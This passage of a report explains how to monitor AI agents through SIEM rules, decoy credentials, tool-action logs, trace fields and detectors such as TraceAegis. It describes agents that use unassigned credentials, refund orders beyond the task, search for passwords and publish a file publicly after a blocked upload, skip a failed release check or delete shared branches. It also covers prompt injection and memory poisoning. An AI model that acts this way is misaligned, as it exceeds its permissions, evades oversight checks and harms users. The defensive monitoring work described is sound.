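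The decoy prevented no more thefts than removing the page did, but it also revealed who had tried. Agents exported the records in all 20 sessions when the real key was on the page and in none when Ghifiardi removed the page. The models were small, and their instructions included the routes to the debugging page and the records, so a stronger agent in a real network might behave differently. However, the first run suggests that decoys work best where an agent would look anyway.

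In another test, a legitimate agent already had the correct key, but it visited the debugging page, used the decoy key it found there instead and lost its access. Ghifiardi counts this alert as a false positive, which is right if the aim is to catch attackers. But the alert arguably identified an AI failure, because the agent had used a credential that nobody had assigned to it.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) reduces the chance of such mix-ups by keeping real credentials in the program that runs the tools and putting only decoys in the text that the model reads, so legitimate work never requires a decoy. The method doesn't cover credentials that an agent passes in a tool call, but the service that receives a decoy could still log the attempt and send the log entry to the SIEM.

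### A correlation rule at work

Most signals are too common to justify an alert by themselves. The following rule therefore combines two of them, an unusual number of database reads and a connection to a new destination:

```
for each outbound connection C by identity A:
    if A has not contacted C.destination in the past 30 days:
        n = number of records A read in the 10 minutes before C
        if n > 3 * usual_reads(A):
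            raise alert (A, C.destination, n)
```

`usual_reads(A)` is the number of records that the identity normally reads in ten minutes. For the billing agent, that number is 100, so the rule requires more than 300. The events below are invented.

| Time | Identity | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | billing-agent | Reads 80 records | |
| 09:04 | billing-agent | Contacts the company's bank, a known destination | No alert |
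| 10:00 | billing-agent | Reads 240 records | |
| 10:06 | billing-agent | Reads 180 records | |
| 10:08 | billing-agent | Contacts files.example for the first time | Alert: 420 records |
| 10:30 | billing-agent | Reads 500 records | |
| 10:33 | billing-agent | Contacts files.example again | No alert: destination no longer new |
| 11:00 | billing-agent | Reads 900 records | |
| 11:14 | billing-agent | Contacts upload.example for the first time | No alert: reads too long ago |
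| 13:00 | billing-agent | Reads 500 records | |
| 13:05 | shared-proxy | Contacts share.example for the first time | No alert: different identity |

The rule adds up the two reads before 10:08, neither of which would have exceeded the limit alone, but it then misses three larger transfers. It misses the second upload to files.example because, after the first, it no longer treats the destination as new. A better rule would treat a destination as new until a person has approved it. A longer window would catch the upload at 11:14, but would also match more unrelated events. At 13:05 the data leaves through a proxy that many programs share, so the SIEM can connect it to the agent only if the proxy records which program sent the request.

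The alert at 10:08 could also have an innocent cause. The finance department may have hired an auditor who receives files through files.example. The alert doesn't show what the agent sent or whether it had permission, so an analyst would have to find out.

### Baselines for people and for agents

A behavioural baseline calculates `usual_reads` from past activity. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) does this for employees with a moving average that gives recent activity more weight. With a weight of 0.2, for example, the new average is 0.2 times today's figure plus 0.8 times the old average. If someone who averages 100 downloads a day makes 200, the average rises to 120. The framework also compares people with others in the same role, so that a busy week for the whole sales team doesn't produce an alert for every member.

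The Australian Signals Directorate expects building a baseline to take at least several weeks of collecting logs, investigating unusual activity and adjusting alerts. It also warns that if an attacker is already in the network, the baseline may include the attack as normal activity. The same would happen with an AI agent that has read too many files since its first day.

An agent's workload can change far more abruptly than an employee's. It might summarise ten contracts on Monday and fifty thousand on Tuesday because someone asked it to. A large jump is more suspicious in an employee, who can only read so much in a day. Because an agent has no such limit, slow growth is also harder to catch. Suppose an agent reads 10% more records each day and the rule raises an alert if the daily figure is more than twice its moving average. With the weight of 0.2, the daily figure never exceeds one and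 a half times the average. After 30 days, the agent reads about 17 times as many records as at the start without having triggered an alert.

Updates to the model or its prompt can also make a baseline outdated. A new model may complete the same task with different tools or twice as many database queries, and all copies of the agent may change overnight. Comparing each copy with its peers then shows nothing unusual, because they have all changed in the same way. If the company updates the model every month and a baseline takes several weeks to build, the baseline describes current behaviour for only a few days. Recording the model and prompt version with each event would at least let analysts see when a shift coincided with an update. Fixed limits, such as a maximum number of records per task, could provide some protection while the baseline adjusts.

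In Computer Weekly's *Exabeam*, Steve Wilson of the security vendor Exabeam argues that baselines should include agents as a third class alongside users and devices. He thinks tracking their behaviour is more promising than trying to recognise every malicious prompt, which could be in any language or hidden in an image. His company sells this kind of analysis, but the argument still makes sense for attacks that change what an agent does. An agent that has always done something wrong, however, would look normal against its own baseline.

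### Shared accounts and attribution

Baselines become much less useful when several agents share an account. Suppose four agents each read 1,000 records an hour and a fifth reads 20. If the fifth suddenly reads 1,000, its activity has increased fiftyfold, but the account's total has risen only 24%, from 4,020 to 5,000. Similarly, if analysts silence an alert on the account because one agent legitimately reads large tables, they also silence it for the other four.

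Shared accounts also make it harder to act on an alert, because disabling one stops every agent that uses it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, recommends that companies give each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, keep a registry of approved agents, and deny access to any agent not on it. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, where every agent had a signed identity, the system could cut off three agents that used the decoy while the others kept their access.

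An agent's separate identity doesn't show who it was acting for. Wilson says security teams are still working out how closely to associate an agent's actions with its user. Logging both the agent and the user avoids having to choose between them. *Security Event Framework for AI Systems* (Iqbal, 2025) proposes separate fields for the user, the agent and the session, plus a reference to the event that led to the current one. With these fields, an analyst can trace what happened when an employee asked one agent for a report and that agent gave part of the work to another. The proposal is an individual draft that expired in June 2026, so products don't have to follow it.

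SC Media, a security trade publication, suggests testing whether the system can produce the whole chain from any agent credential in use back to a person within two minutes. If it can't, responders may restrict the wrong agent during an incident while the one that gave the order keeps running.

### What rules and baselines catch in tests

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compares several detection methods in a simulated company with 35 log sources and 26 types of attack. Some methods combine weak signals into a risk score for each person, machine or service. A signal counts for less if its rule fires often. Its weight is *w* = *s* / (1 + *f*/10), where *s* is its original score and *f* is the number of times the rule fires a day. Each new signal raises the risk *r* to 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*).

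For example, a sign-in from a new machine might score 0.9 and come from a rule that fires five times a day, which gives it a weight of 0.6. A connection to a new destination that scores 0.6, from a rule that fires ten times a day, has a weight of 0.3. If they occur close together, the combined risk is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72, which is above Canale's alert threshold of 0.7, although neither signal reaches it alone. The risk halves every six hours, so the same two signals a day apart would not raise an alert.

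| Method | Attacks found | False alarms a day | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on single entries | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Correlation rules | 69% | 4,310 | 0% |
| Correlation rules with learned exceptions | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Behavioural baselines alone | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Tuned rules with combined risk scores | 63% | 11 | 63% |
| The same, with risk spread to linked identities | 71% | 19 | 71% |

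Correlation on its own made little difference. The exceptions removed nearly all the false alarms but also caused some attacks to be missed, and the risk scores recovered some of these. Spreading risk to linked identities helped most with attacks that left evidence in several systems. An agent's actions often leave evidence in several systems too, which is a reason to link its identity to the machines and accounts it uses.

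These figures probably overstate what a real SIEM would achieve. The simulated company logged everything and had complete tables of identities. On real sign-in logs, Canale's methods found the attackers' activity only once within the limit of ten false alarms. The simulated attacks came from intruders, insiders and misused services, not from AI agents that misunderstood a task. When Canale tested a complete system on attack types that had not been used to tune it, the system found 17% of them. That result may better indicate how well a SIEM would detect agent failures, since few companies have had enough of them to tune their rules.

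Vendors' figures deserve even more caution. Iqbal, who works for the security company Zscaler, claims to recognise unapproved AI programs from network traffic with more than 95% accuracy. The supporting data covers 28 minutes at one company, and all 57 connections the method identified came from a single code editor. CrowdStrike claims, according to IT Brew, that detected risky behaviour is growing 2.5 times as fast among agents as among humans. As with near-miss counts, the cause may only be more agents and closer monitoring.

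### Authorised actions that are wrong for the task

A SIEM is poor at detecting an agent that uses its permissions for the wrong purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate (August 2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for a user. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it. In a SIEM, one deleted waiting-list entry would look like any other cancellation. SC Media says standard correlation rules look for bursts of activity and known attack patterns, and this case involved neither.

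An attacker can exploit the same weakness. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes an attacker who takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs appear legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action, which delays detection.

SC Media's answer is to send the SIEM more information about agents. It advises against a separate monitoring system for AI, which it expects to become "a second console nobody watches". The SIEM already has the sign-in, computer and network records with which analysts need to compare an agent's actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise want companies to manage AI security within their existing security frameworks. For the agent that ordered four hundred chairs, an event with the necessary information might look like this:

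```
agent:          purchasing-agent-07
on behalf of:   office manager
task:           compare prices for office furniture
allowed tools:  search_offers, read_offer
action:         place_order, 400 chairs
```

A rule can now raise an alert because `place_order` is not among the allowed tools. The list of allowed tools should come from the system that assigned the task, since an agent that misunderstood the task might also describe it wrongly. SC Media's sample rule contains this condition and three others: a credential in an unexpected environment, output more than three standard deviations above average, and too many calls to other systems. Any one of them triggers an alert, so an unusually long but legitimate report would too.

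A list of tools isn't always enough. If the office manager had asked for four chairs, `place_order` would have been allowed and the rule would have missed an order for four hundred. The task description would also need limits on quantities and targets. The gym assistant may have needed permission to change bookings, but only those of its own user. The gym might not have been able to check this, because the user gave the task to the assistant and the gym's systems may have received only the resulting requests.

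Sending everything to the SIEM isn't practical either. Agents produce large, repetitive logs, and most SIEM vendors charge by volume. The Australian SIEM guidance recommends storing original logs in a separate repository and passing only those with security value to the SIEM. For agents, the SIEM could receive short events like the one above, each with a reference to the full trace.

SC Media acknowledges that most companies don't have a registry with enough detail about each agent's expected tools and tasks. It suggests starting with a manual list of the agents involved in high-risk work, their owners and the tools they may use. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises comments that organisations sent to NIST. In their comments, Partnership on AI, Splunk and CSET all describe logging standards for agents as underdeveloped. Without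 a common standard, a company that uses agents from three vendors may have to translate three event formats into one before a single rule can test them all.

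## What application and tool-action logs record

A SIEM can help analysts notice that an agent has strayed from its task only if another system records both the task and the agent's actions. The software that runs the agent is the obvious place to record them. This software varies widely in how much it keeps, and common defaults omit the most important details.

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers. Lena Hoffmann writes that the kettle from order 5012 arrived broken and asks for her €40 back. The agent looks up her orders, reads the shop's refund policy and refunds the kettle. It then refunds a toaster (order 5013, €60) and a coffee machine (order 5014, €250), although she has no complaint about either. The payment service accepts all three refunds and, as with the order for chairs, there is no error message.

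### Four levels of detail

The application log has the least detail. It typically holds the time of a request, the session number, the response time and any error. For Ms Hoffmann's chat, it contains one request that the agent answered successfully.

A gateway between the agent and its tools can log each tool call that passes through it. If the agent issues three refunds when the customer asked for only one, this log will contain all three, with their order numbers and amounts. The customer's request will usually be missing because the gateway has no access to the chat.

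A full trace adds the prompts, the text the agent retrieved and the model's outputs, in order. In this case, the trace shows that the agent's policy search returned a page about lost parcels, which instructs staff to refund every order in the shipment. This likely explains the extra refunds.

A log of the function calls inside the program is more detailed than a trace. The single step "search policy" in a trace may involve dozens of function calls that choose a folder, open files and select passages. A log of them could show that the program opened the lost-parcels page because somebody had saved it in the folder for damaged goods. Companies rarely have such a log. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) explains that developers may not foresee which calls will matter in an attack, or they switch off complete logging because it slows the program down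 or raises privacy concerns.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found logging at three places: whole runs, single calls to models or tools, and messages between agents. Logging the messages matters if the shop's chat agent hands refunds to a separate payments agent. Without the handover message, the payments agent's log starts with an instruction to refund three orders, and the agent appears to have done what it was told.

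The survey also distinguishes logging code inside the agent's software from interception at a boundary such as a gateway. Code inside the software can record what the model read, but developers have to add it to every tool. A gateway covers every program that uses it, whoever wrote the program. But if the shop's agent can run its own code and has the payment password, it could issue a refund without the logging code or the gateway recording the call.

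### The refunds in four systems

The following entries show what each system might record. Ms Hoffmann also typed her card number into the chat.

```
DLP console
14:01:50  support chat       payment card number, 1 match, logged

SIEM
14:02:10  support-agent-03   payments.example, request accepted
14:02:13  support-agent-03   payments.example, request accepted
14:02:16  support-agent-03   payments.example, request accepted

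Application log
14:01:50  session 8841       request received
14:02:19  session 8841       response sent, status OK

Tool-action log              (task: refund order 5012)
14:02:09  issue_refund       order 5012, €40    requested
14:02:10  issue_refund       order 5012, €40    completed
14:02:12  issue_refund       order 5013, €60    requested
14:02:13  issue_refund       order 5013, €60    completed
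14:02:15  issue_refund       order 5014, €250   requested
14:02:16  issue_refund       order 5014, €250   completed
```

The DLP entry is correct but unrelated to the fault. An analyst who investigated it would find that a customer had typed her own card number, and would probably close the alert. The SIEM shows a known account contacting a known destination three times, and three more refunds don't stand out if the agent issues hundreds a day. The application log records only a successful chat.

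The tool-action log is the only one of the four that shows the fault before the second refund. At 14:02:12 the agent requests a refund for order 5013, though its task covers only order 5012, and the money moves one second later. No one can read the entry and react in a second, so a program has to compare the two order numbers and hold the call.

This also requires the platform to write an entry when the agent requests the call. If it writes only one entry, when the call ends, the mismatch doesn't appear until 14:02:13, which is too late for the toaster. A fast check could still save the €250 for the coffee machine.

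A full trace might reveal the problem even earlier. A model can request several tool calls in one response, and if it had requested all three refunds at once, the trace would have shown the mismatch before any money moved. However, a check would have to read the trace during the session to catch the mismatch in time, and many companies would open it only after a complaint.

### The fields of a useful record

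The table lists the fields that an investigator would want for the second refund.

| Field | Value for the second refund | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | support-agent-03 | Which agent should staff stop? |
| User | customer 7719 | For whom was it acting? |
| Task | refund order 5012 | What was it supposed to do? |
| Tool | issue_refund | What kind of action did it take? |
| Arguments | order 5013, €60 | What did the action affect, and how much was at stake? |
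| Permission decision | allowed: refunds up to €300 | Which rule let the action through? |
| Approval | none required | Did a person agree to this exact action? |
| Result | success, refund R-902 | Did it take effect, and what must staff reverse? |
| Time | requested 14:02:12, completed 14:02:13 | In what order did things happen, and could anyone have stepped in? |
| Model and prompt version | model 4.1, prompt 27 | Did the behaviour start with an update? |
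| Previous step | search_policy, step 3 | What had the agent just read? |

Order 5013 exists and belongs to the customer, and €60 is below the limit, so no single field shows the fault. The refund is wrong only in relation to the task, so a record that omits the task looks correct.

As with the furniture order, the task should not come from the agent's own description. Here it comes from Ms Hoffmann's message, so a program has to extract "order 5012" from the text before the agent starts work. That program can also make mistakes. If she had mentioned the toaster in passing, the program might have added order 5013 to the permitted refunds.

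The permission decision shows which control needs repair. The payment service correctly applied its €300 limit to each refund, but the three refunds totalled €350. Applying the limit to the whole chat would have blocked the third. Wang and colleagues count permission information only if the log contains what determined whether the agent could act, such as an access scope or an authorisation rule, and not just the agent's name.

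An approval is useful as evidence only if the record ties it to one action. Suppose the shop requires a supervisor to approve refunds, and the supervisor sees "Refund requested, approve?" for Ms Hoffmann's case. If the log contains only the supervisor's name and "approved", nobody can tell later whether the supervisor agreed to €40 or €350. The entry should include the order and amount the supervisor saw, and the platform should ask for approval again if either changes.

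The link to the previous step matters most when the cause is something the agent read. Sometimes that text comes from another session. In an attack Cai and colleagues investigated on Quivr, an open-source chat assistant, an attacker's message entered the assistant's stored memory, and the assistant later retrieved it while chatting with a different user. The second user's trace contains the harmful text but not its origin. To make the origin traceable, each memory entry would need a reference to the session that created it.

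### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for software monitoring data, has been developing shared field names for generative AI so that companies would not have to translate between vendors' formats. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with its start and end time. A span can refer to the larger operation it belongs to, so a session's spans form a tree with the chat at the top and the model and tool calls below it.

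An April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines separate spans for model calls, tool calls and retrieval. A tool-call span must include the operation type, and an error type if the call failed. The conventions recommend including the tool's name, type, description and call number. The arguments and result are "opt-in", so software should leave them out unless the developer asks for them.

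With these defaults, the shop would have three spans called `execute_tool issue_refund`, without order numbers or amounts. A rule that allows one refund per chat would still raise an alert, but it would also raise one when a customer returns two items, and it would miss a single refund for the wrong order. The shop needs the tool call's arguments to tell these cases apart.

Recording prompts, outputs and the documents an agent retrieves is also opt-in. Even if the shop turns on document recording, the conventions require only an identifier and a relevance score for each document. The trace might contain "policy-17, score 0.91" but not the text of the page. If someone has edited the page since, the investigator will find the new wording and may wrongly think the agent misread it.

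The tool-call span has no field for the user, the permission decision or an approval. TinyFish, which criticises the conventions on compliance grounds, also finds no event type for a human approval and nothing that links an approval to the action. Companies can add their own fields, but a rule written for one product may not work with another.

Detection can also come too late, because software that follows OpenTelemetry usually sends a span only after the operation has ended. The span for the second refund would arrive after the money had gone. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters to the developers the conventions serve, who want to find out why an application was slow, expensive or wrong. But a company that wants to stop an action needs a check before the tool call, for example at the gateway.

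The field names may still change, because the conventions have the status "Development". According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 changed the part on generative AI. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, existing software that follows version 1.36 or earlier should keep its old format unless the developer opts in to the new one. A company can therefore have both names in its logs, and a rule that searches for only one will silently miss agents that use the other.

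In June 2026 the project moved the conventions into their own repository so they could develop independently. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a blog post from another vendor, Wang (2026) found no official release there by 21 August. Companies that build detection rules on the conventions should at least record which version each product uses.

Wang and colleagues warn that records with the same structure don't necessarily mean the same thing. One product might record "success" when the payment service receives a refund request, and another only when the money reaches the customer.

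### When a trace does not identify the cause

Cai and colleagues describe an investigation in which a trace narrows down the cause but isn't enough to identify the responsible function call. A user of GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent that searches for information and writes reports, complains that one report contains false information, although other tasks went well. The analyst receives the report, the program's source code and a log of the user's question, the research plan, the web pages visited and the requests to the model provider.

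The analyst considers three explanations: the model invented the information, someone manipulated a web page, or someone planted a false document in the agent's knowledge base, a collection of files it draws on. The log is enough to rule out the first two. But the knowledge base may hold hundreds of files, and the log doesn't record the function call that loaded the harmful text or the call's arguments, so the analyst can't tell the user which file to delete.

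The source code isn't much help by itself. An automatic analysis finds 1,895 calls that could have brought outside text into the program. Comparing the code with the log rules out the calls that the program couldn't have reached in this run, but 1,518 remain. Reading the code around each one to find out what it does would take an analyst hours. The call that brought the text in is `loader.load()`, whose name doesn't show that it opens a file from the knowledge base.

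Cai and colleagues built a tool called Origin to shorten this search. It first traces how data can flow through the program from the result of every such call. It then groups functions by whether they receive input, plan and act, recall stored information, or assemble a prompt. This grouping requires developers to label some functions, between 2.4% and 8.9% of them in the five applications tested. The analyst can then query which stored information could flow into a prompt and from there into an action, and run a second query about specific variables to trace the exact path.

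For the false report, the first query reduced the data-flow graph from 7,284 points to 2,213. The second returned four possible paths, from which the analyst identified the correct call. Across eight attacks on five applications, the first query left between 6% and 36% of the graph, and the analyst found the right call every time. Five of the attacks took two queries each, and the other three took four. Three existing code-analysis tools failed to confirm the path in 23 of 24 attempts, even though they were given the correct starting point.

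The perfect score on eight cases is encouraging, but Origin's developers did the investigating themselves and knew the correct answers when they judged the results. Function grouping was less reliable, with precision and recall between 0.70 and 0.88. More importantly, Origin is for applications whose code fixes the order of steps. If a model decides at run time which tool to use next, investigators generally can't tell from the source code which call brought in the harmful text. The refund agent probably works this way, so the shop would depend even more on what it logged at the time.

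The study also suggests that, once an analyst has found the responsible call, developers can easily add a line that logs its arguments just before it runs. In GPT-Researcher, that line would have recorded the name of the file. A company could do the same in advance wherever its agent loads outside text, which is much less work than logging every function call.

### What developers and deployers should keep

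*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* bases its recommendations for logging on the causes that an investigator has to tell apart. It recommends that developers and deployers (the organisations that put an agent to use) store the complete inputs and outputs of the model and the other parts of the system by default. These include system prompts, user prompts, outside text, the model's written reasoning where it exists, and any filter results. Each entry should have a time, an anonymised user and session number, location data, and an identifier for the model or component.

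This is nearly the opposite of OpenTelemetry's default, under which software records none of the prompts or outputs. That default suits everyday monitoring, where recording content is expensive and legally risky, while the paper covers what an investigator will lack months later. In the shop's case, anyone looking into the incident can discover the lost-parcels page only if the software recorded the content.

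For tools, the paper recommends keeping the actions the agent took or attempted, the information it got back, the instructions it had for the tool and how it obtained access. Developers should also keep the tool's state before, during and after use. In the refund example, this includes the status of all three orders before the agent touched them. Without that record, staff may not be able to tell whether the toaster had already been refunded last week for a good reason.

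Some of this information doesn't appear in an ordinary activity log. A browser agent may leave a series of screenshots, which don't show that the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. Users may also have some of the evidence, such as the permissions they gave the agent, and the paper suggests that developers ask them to share it voluntarily.

Developers should also keep a change log for every model version, recording changes to training data, feedback, learning methods and the surrounding code. If the extra refunds began on the day of an update, an investigator would check this log to see what had changed. After a serious incident, investigators may need to rerun the case with the same model version and settings, which they can't do if the developer has deleted that version.

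The paper applies its list to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Public notices described what could happen, but not how the instructions got past Copilot's defences or why the model followed them. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, any written reasoning and the changes Microsoft made. The paper notes that written reasoning doesn't always match how the model reached its output, so it would be weak evidence.

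### Private data, storage and retention

A complete trace of Ms Hoffmann's chat contains her name, her card number, her complaint and everything she has bought. Developers debugging the system can read it even if they have no access to the shop's customer database. The log is therefore a new collection of sensitive data, which data loss prevention (DLP) rules may not cover.

OpenTelemetry gives developers three choices: record no content, record it in the spans, or store it separately and put only a reference in the span. It recommends separate storage for production systems with sensitive data or large volumes, because a company can then restrict access to the content. For example, most staff could see that an agent made three refunds, but only an investigator could open the chat. However, a common way to record these references was still on the to-do list in the April version.

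Masking private data before storage is another option, but it can destroy evidence. Ms Hoffmann's name can be replaced with a number without harm, but removing order numbers would hide the fault. The conventions also let software shorten long messages to save space, which may cut off a hidden instruction at the end of a web page. For tool calls, a sensible compromise is to keep identifiers and amounts in full and mask free text.

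Full traces also grow quickly, because an agent usually sends the whole conversation to the model again at every step. If each of ten steps adds 2,000 tokens, the prompts grow from 2,000 tokens to 20,000 and total 110,000. Storing each new piece only once would take 20,000 tokens. At about four bytes per token and 100,000 sessions a day, that is 8 gigabytes a day instead of 44. However, an investigator must then reassemble the prompts and can't be sure that the software sent exactly those pieces.

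How long to keep traces depends on how long incidents stay hidden. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies. The paper recommends a similar approach, with a standard period for everyone that can be extended for an investigation. But an extension helps only if somebody notices the problem before the records are deleted. The fabricated police tip of July 2026 went undetected for 72 days, by which time a company with a 30-day limit would have deleted its records of such an event.

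The paper therefore suggests longer storage from the start for agents that could do more damage, such as those that can make purchases or advise on money. The refund agent would qualify. Some business customers, however, have an agreement under which the AI provider stores no data. They have to keep their own traces, or investigators will have none to examine.

A company could also keep different parts of its logs for different periods. It might keep the short tool-action records for two years and the full traces for 90 days. If a customer complained after six months, the company could still establish which orders the agent had refunded and under which permission, but not what the agent had read.

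### Missing and altered entries

A log can have gaps that its readers don't notice. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add logging by hand for any tool calls that automatic logging doesn't cover, so calls to a tool added in a hurry may not be logged. Companies also often store only a sample of their traces to save money. If the shop keeps one in ten, it will probably have no trace of Ms Hoffmann's chat. Sampling works for measuring average speed but not for finding rare failures, so companies should keep the trace of every tool call that moves money or deletes data.

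The simplest check for gaps is to compare the log with a record that somebody else keeps. For example, if the payment service lists 412 refunds for a day and the tool-action log has 409, three refunds bypassed the log or the software failed to record them. This comparison requires no AI and would reveal refunds that an agent made by using the payment password directly.

Somebody could also change the log afterwards. Besides keeping agents away from the log, a company can send each entry at once to a separate system and use a hash chain to make later changes visible. For each entry, the software calculates a hash from the entry and the hash before it:

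hash(*n*) = H(hash(*n* − 1), entry(*n*))

If someone changes the second refund from order 5013 to order 5012, the hash for that entry and all later hashes no longer match. A person with full control of the file could recalculate all of them. To detect this, the company regularly copies the latest hash to a place that neither the agent nor the log's administrators can change, because a recalculated chain won't match the copy.

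A hash chain protects only the entries the software wrote. It can't reveal a call that nobody logged or an entry that was false when written, because a false entry can still have a valid hash. The comparison with the payment service can catch both problems, so it is the more useful check for the shop.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include AI for hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, to the provider's monitoring after the sale, and to deployers' monitoring of the system in use.

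Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act doesn't expressly require logs to include tool arguments, permission decisions or approvals. A provider could argue that an agent's tool calls are "relevant events", but a sparse log might also be accepted until standards or courts settle the question.

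Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is much longer than the 72 days of the police tip or a 30-day default. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. If a vendor hosts the agent, the deployer may have few logs to keep, so it should secure access to the vendor's traces by contract.

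These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. Separate rules set the deadlines for reporting serious incidents to authorities. The refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so the shop's reason to log its tool calls is to find the missing €310.

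## Finding unsafe behaviour in tool-action logs

A shop that logs each refund with its task has the evidence it needs to find the missing €310, but someone still has to pick those entries out of the log. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls an hour, nearly all of them harmless. Companies therefore use software to search for the unsafe ones, ideally before they cause harm.

### Warning signs before the harm

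Suppose an employee asks an agent to put the weekly sales report on an internal drive. The tool-action log for this invented session contains five calls:

```
09:00:04  upload_file      internal drive            refused: no write access
09:00:09  upload_file      internal drive            refused: no write access
09:00:21  search_files     "password", "token"       completed
09:00:40  request_access   storage administrator     refused: needs approval
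09:01:02  upload_file      public file-sharing site  completed
```

The report becomes public at 09:01:02. A company that checks only for outcomes, such as its own files appearing on public websites, can't discover the problem before then. The first sign appears in the log 58 seconds earlier, when the drive rejects the upload. A rejected call changes nothing, but it shows what the agent tried to do. The search for passwords is unrelated to the task, and the agent doesn't need administrator rights to upload one file.

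Real agents have behaved in similar ways. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from the company's internal log of incidents with Claude Code, its coding agent. In one, the agent met a login error and searched settings files for other access keys instead of asking the user. In another, a check before a software release failed, and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a near miss much like the sales report case. After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the file on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check blocked the call.

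Destructive commands leave less time for a warning, because the deletion is itself the harm. The warning has to come from the agent's preparations or from its request to use the tool, before the tool runs. One of Anthropic's users asked an agent to clean up "old branches" (branches are separate lines of work in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to select some of them and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, so listing the server's branches was already a sign that the agent had understood the task too broadly.

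None of these signs proves that anything is wrong. A tool may refuse a call because of a typing error, and retrying is often the right response to a broken connection. At Gusto, a payroll software company that uses Claude Code, the automatic check blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions, according to Anthropic. An alert on every block would flag all of those sessions, so Claude Code returns control to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Some incidents also produce no such signs. For example, the payment service accepted all three of the shop's refunds at the first attempt.

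### Fixed rules

A fixed rule checks the fields of one tool call, or a short series of calls, against conditions that somebody has written, then allows the call, blocks it or raises an alert. Staff can see exactly why a rule fired, and a simple rule is fast enough to run before the tool runs.

A rule that raises an alert after three refused calls in a row would miss the sales report session, because the completed search at 09:00:21 resets the count after two. A rule against searching for passwords would raise an alert 41 seconds before publication. A rule that blocks all uploads to outside addresses would prevent the leak, but it would also stop the marketing department from sending a brochure to its printer.

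Rules typically fail in situations their authors didn't foresee. Claude Code has a list of user permissions too broad to leave active when its automatic check is on, and Anthropic admits that any such list "will inevitably be incomplete". Users also weaken rules that interrupt them. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some system commands run without approval. It puts the figure at 5% for rules that allow every command and another 43% for rules that allow, for example, any Python program. Since a Python program can delete files or send them anywhere, the second type permits almost as much as the first.

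Repetition is another difficult case for rules, because an agent may have good reason to call the same tool ten times. Wang and colleagues describe a method by George and others that checks for both a repeated pattern of calls and similar content in each round. It would flag an agent that reads the same invoice ten times, but not one that reads ten different invoices.

### Comparison with normal sequences

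A behavioural baseline can cover the order of an agent's tool calls as well as their number. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built a detector that uses such a baseline. It takes the order of the tool calls, with their arguments and results, from gateway logs.

One of the agents used to test TraceAegis directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up symptom keywords, analyses the patient's description and then queries one or more departments. TraceAegis uses normal traces to assign each tool to a level. Orthopaedics and psychiatry are on the same level because a patient with ankle pain and anxiety may need both, in either order. TraceAegis then splits each trace into short units, such as a keyword lookup followed by analysis and an orthopaedics query. Finally, a language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurred, for example that patients sent to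 orthopaedics had knee or arm pain.

TraceAegis divides a new trace into units in the same way. If a unit hasn't appeared before, TraceAegis flags the trace. If it has, a language model checks whether the conditions hold. For example, a trace in which the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails this check, even though the order of the calls is normal. TraceAegis outputs a verdict of normal or abnormal, along with the type of violation.

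To test TraceAegis, Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each of two agents, the clinic agent and a purchasing agent for a car manufacturer. Half of the abnormal traces had an unfamiliar sequence, and the other half had a familiar sequence with altered content. As a baseline, they asked language models to judge the traces without TraceAegis. The table shows the results for the two strongest models. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy, which are consistent with a test set of 300 normal and 300 abnormal traces.

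| Agent and language model | Recall, model alone | False positives, model alone | Recall with TraceAegis | False positives with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 5% | 96% | 3% |
| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 78% | 2% | 97% | 8% |
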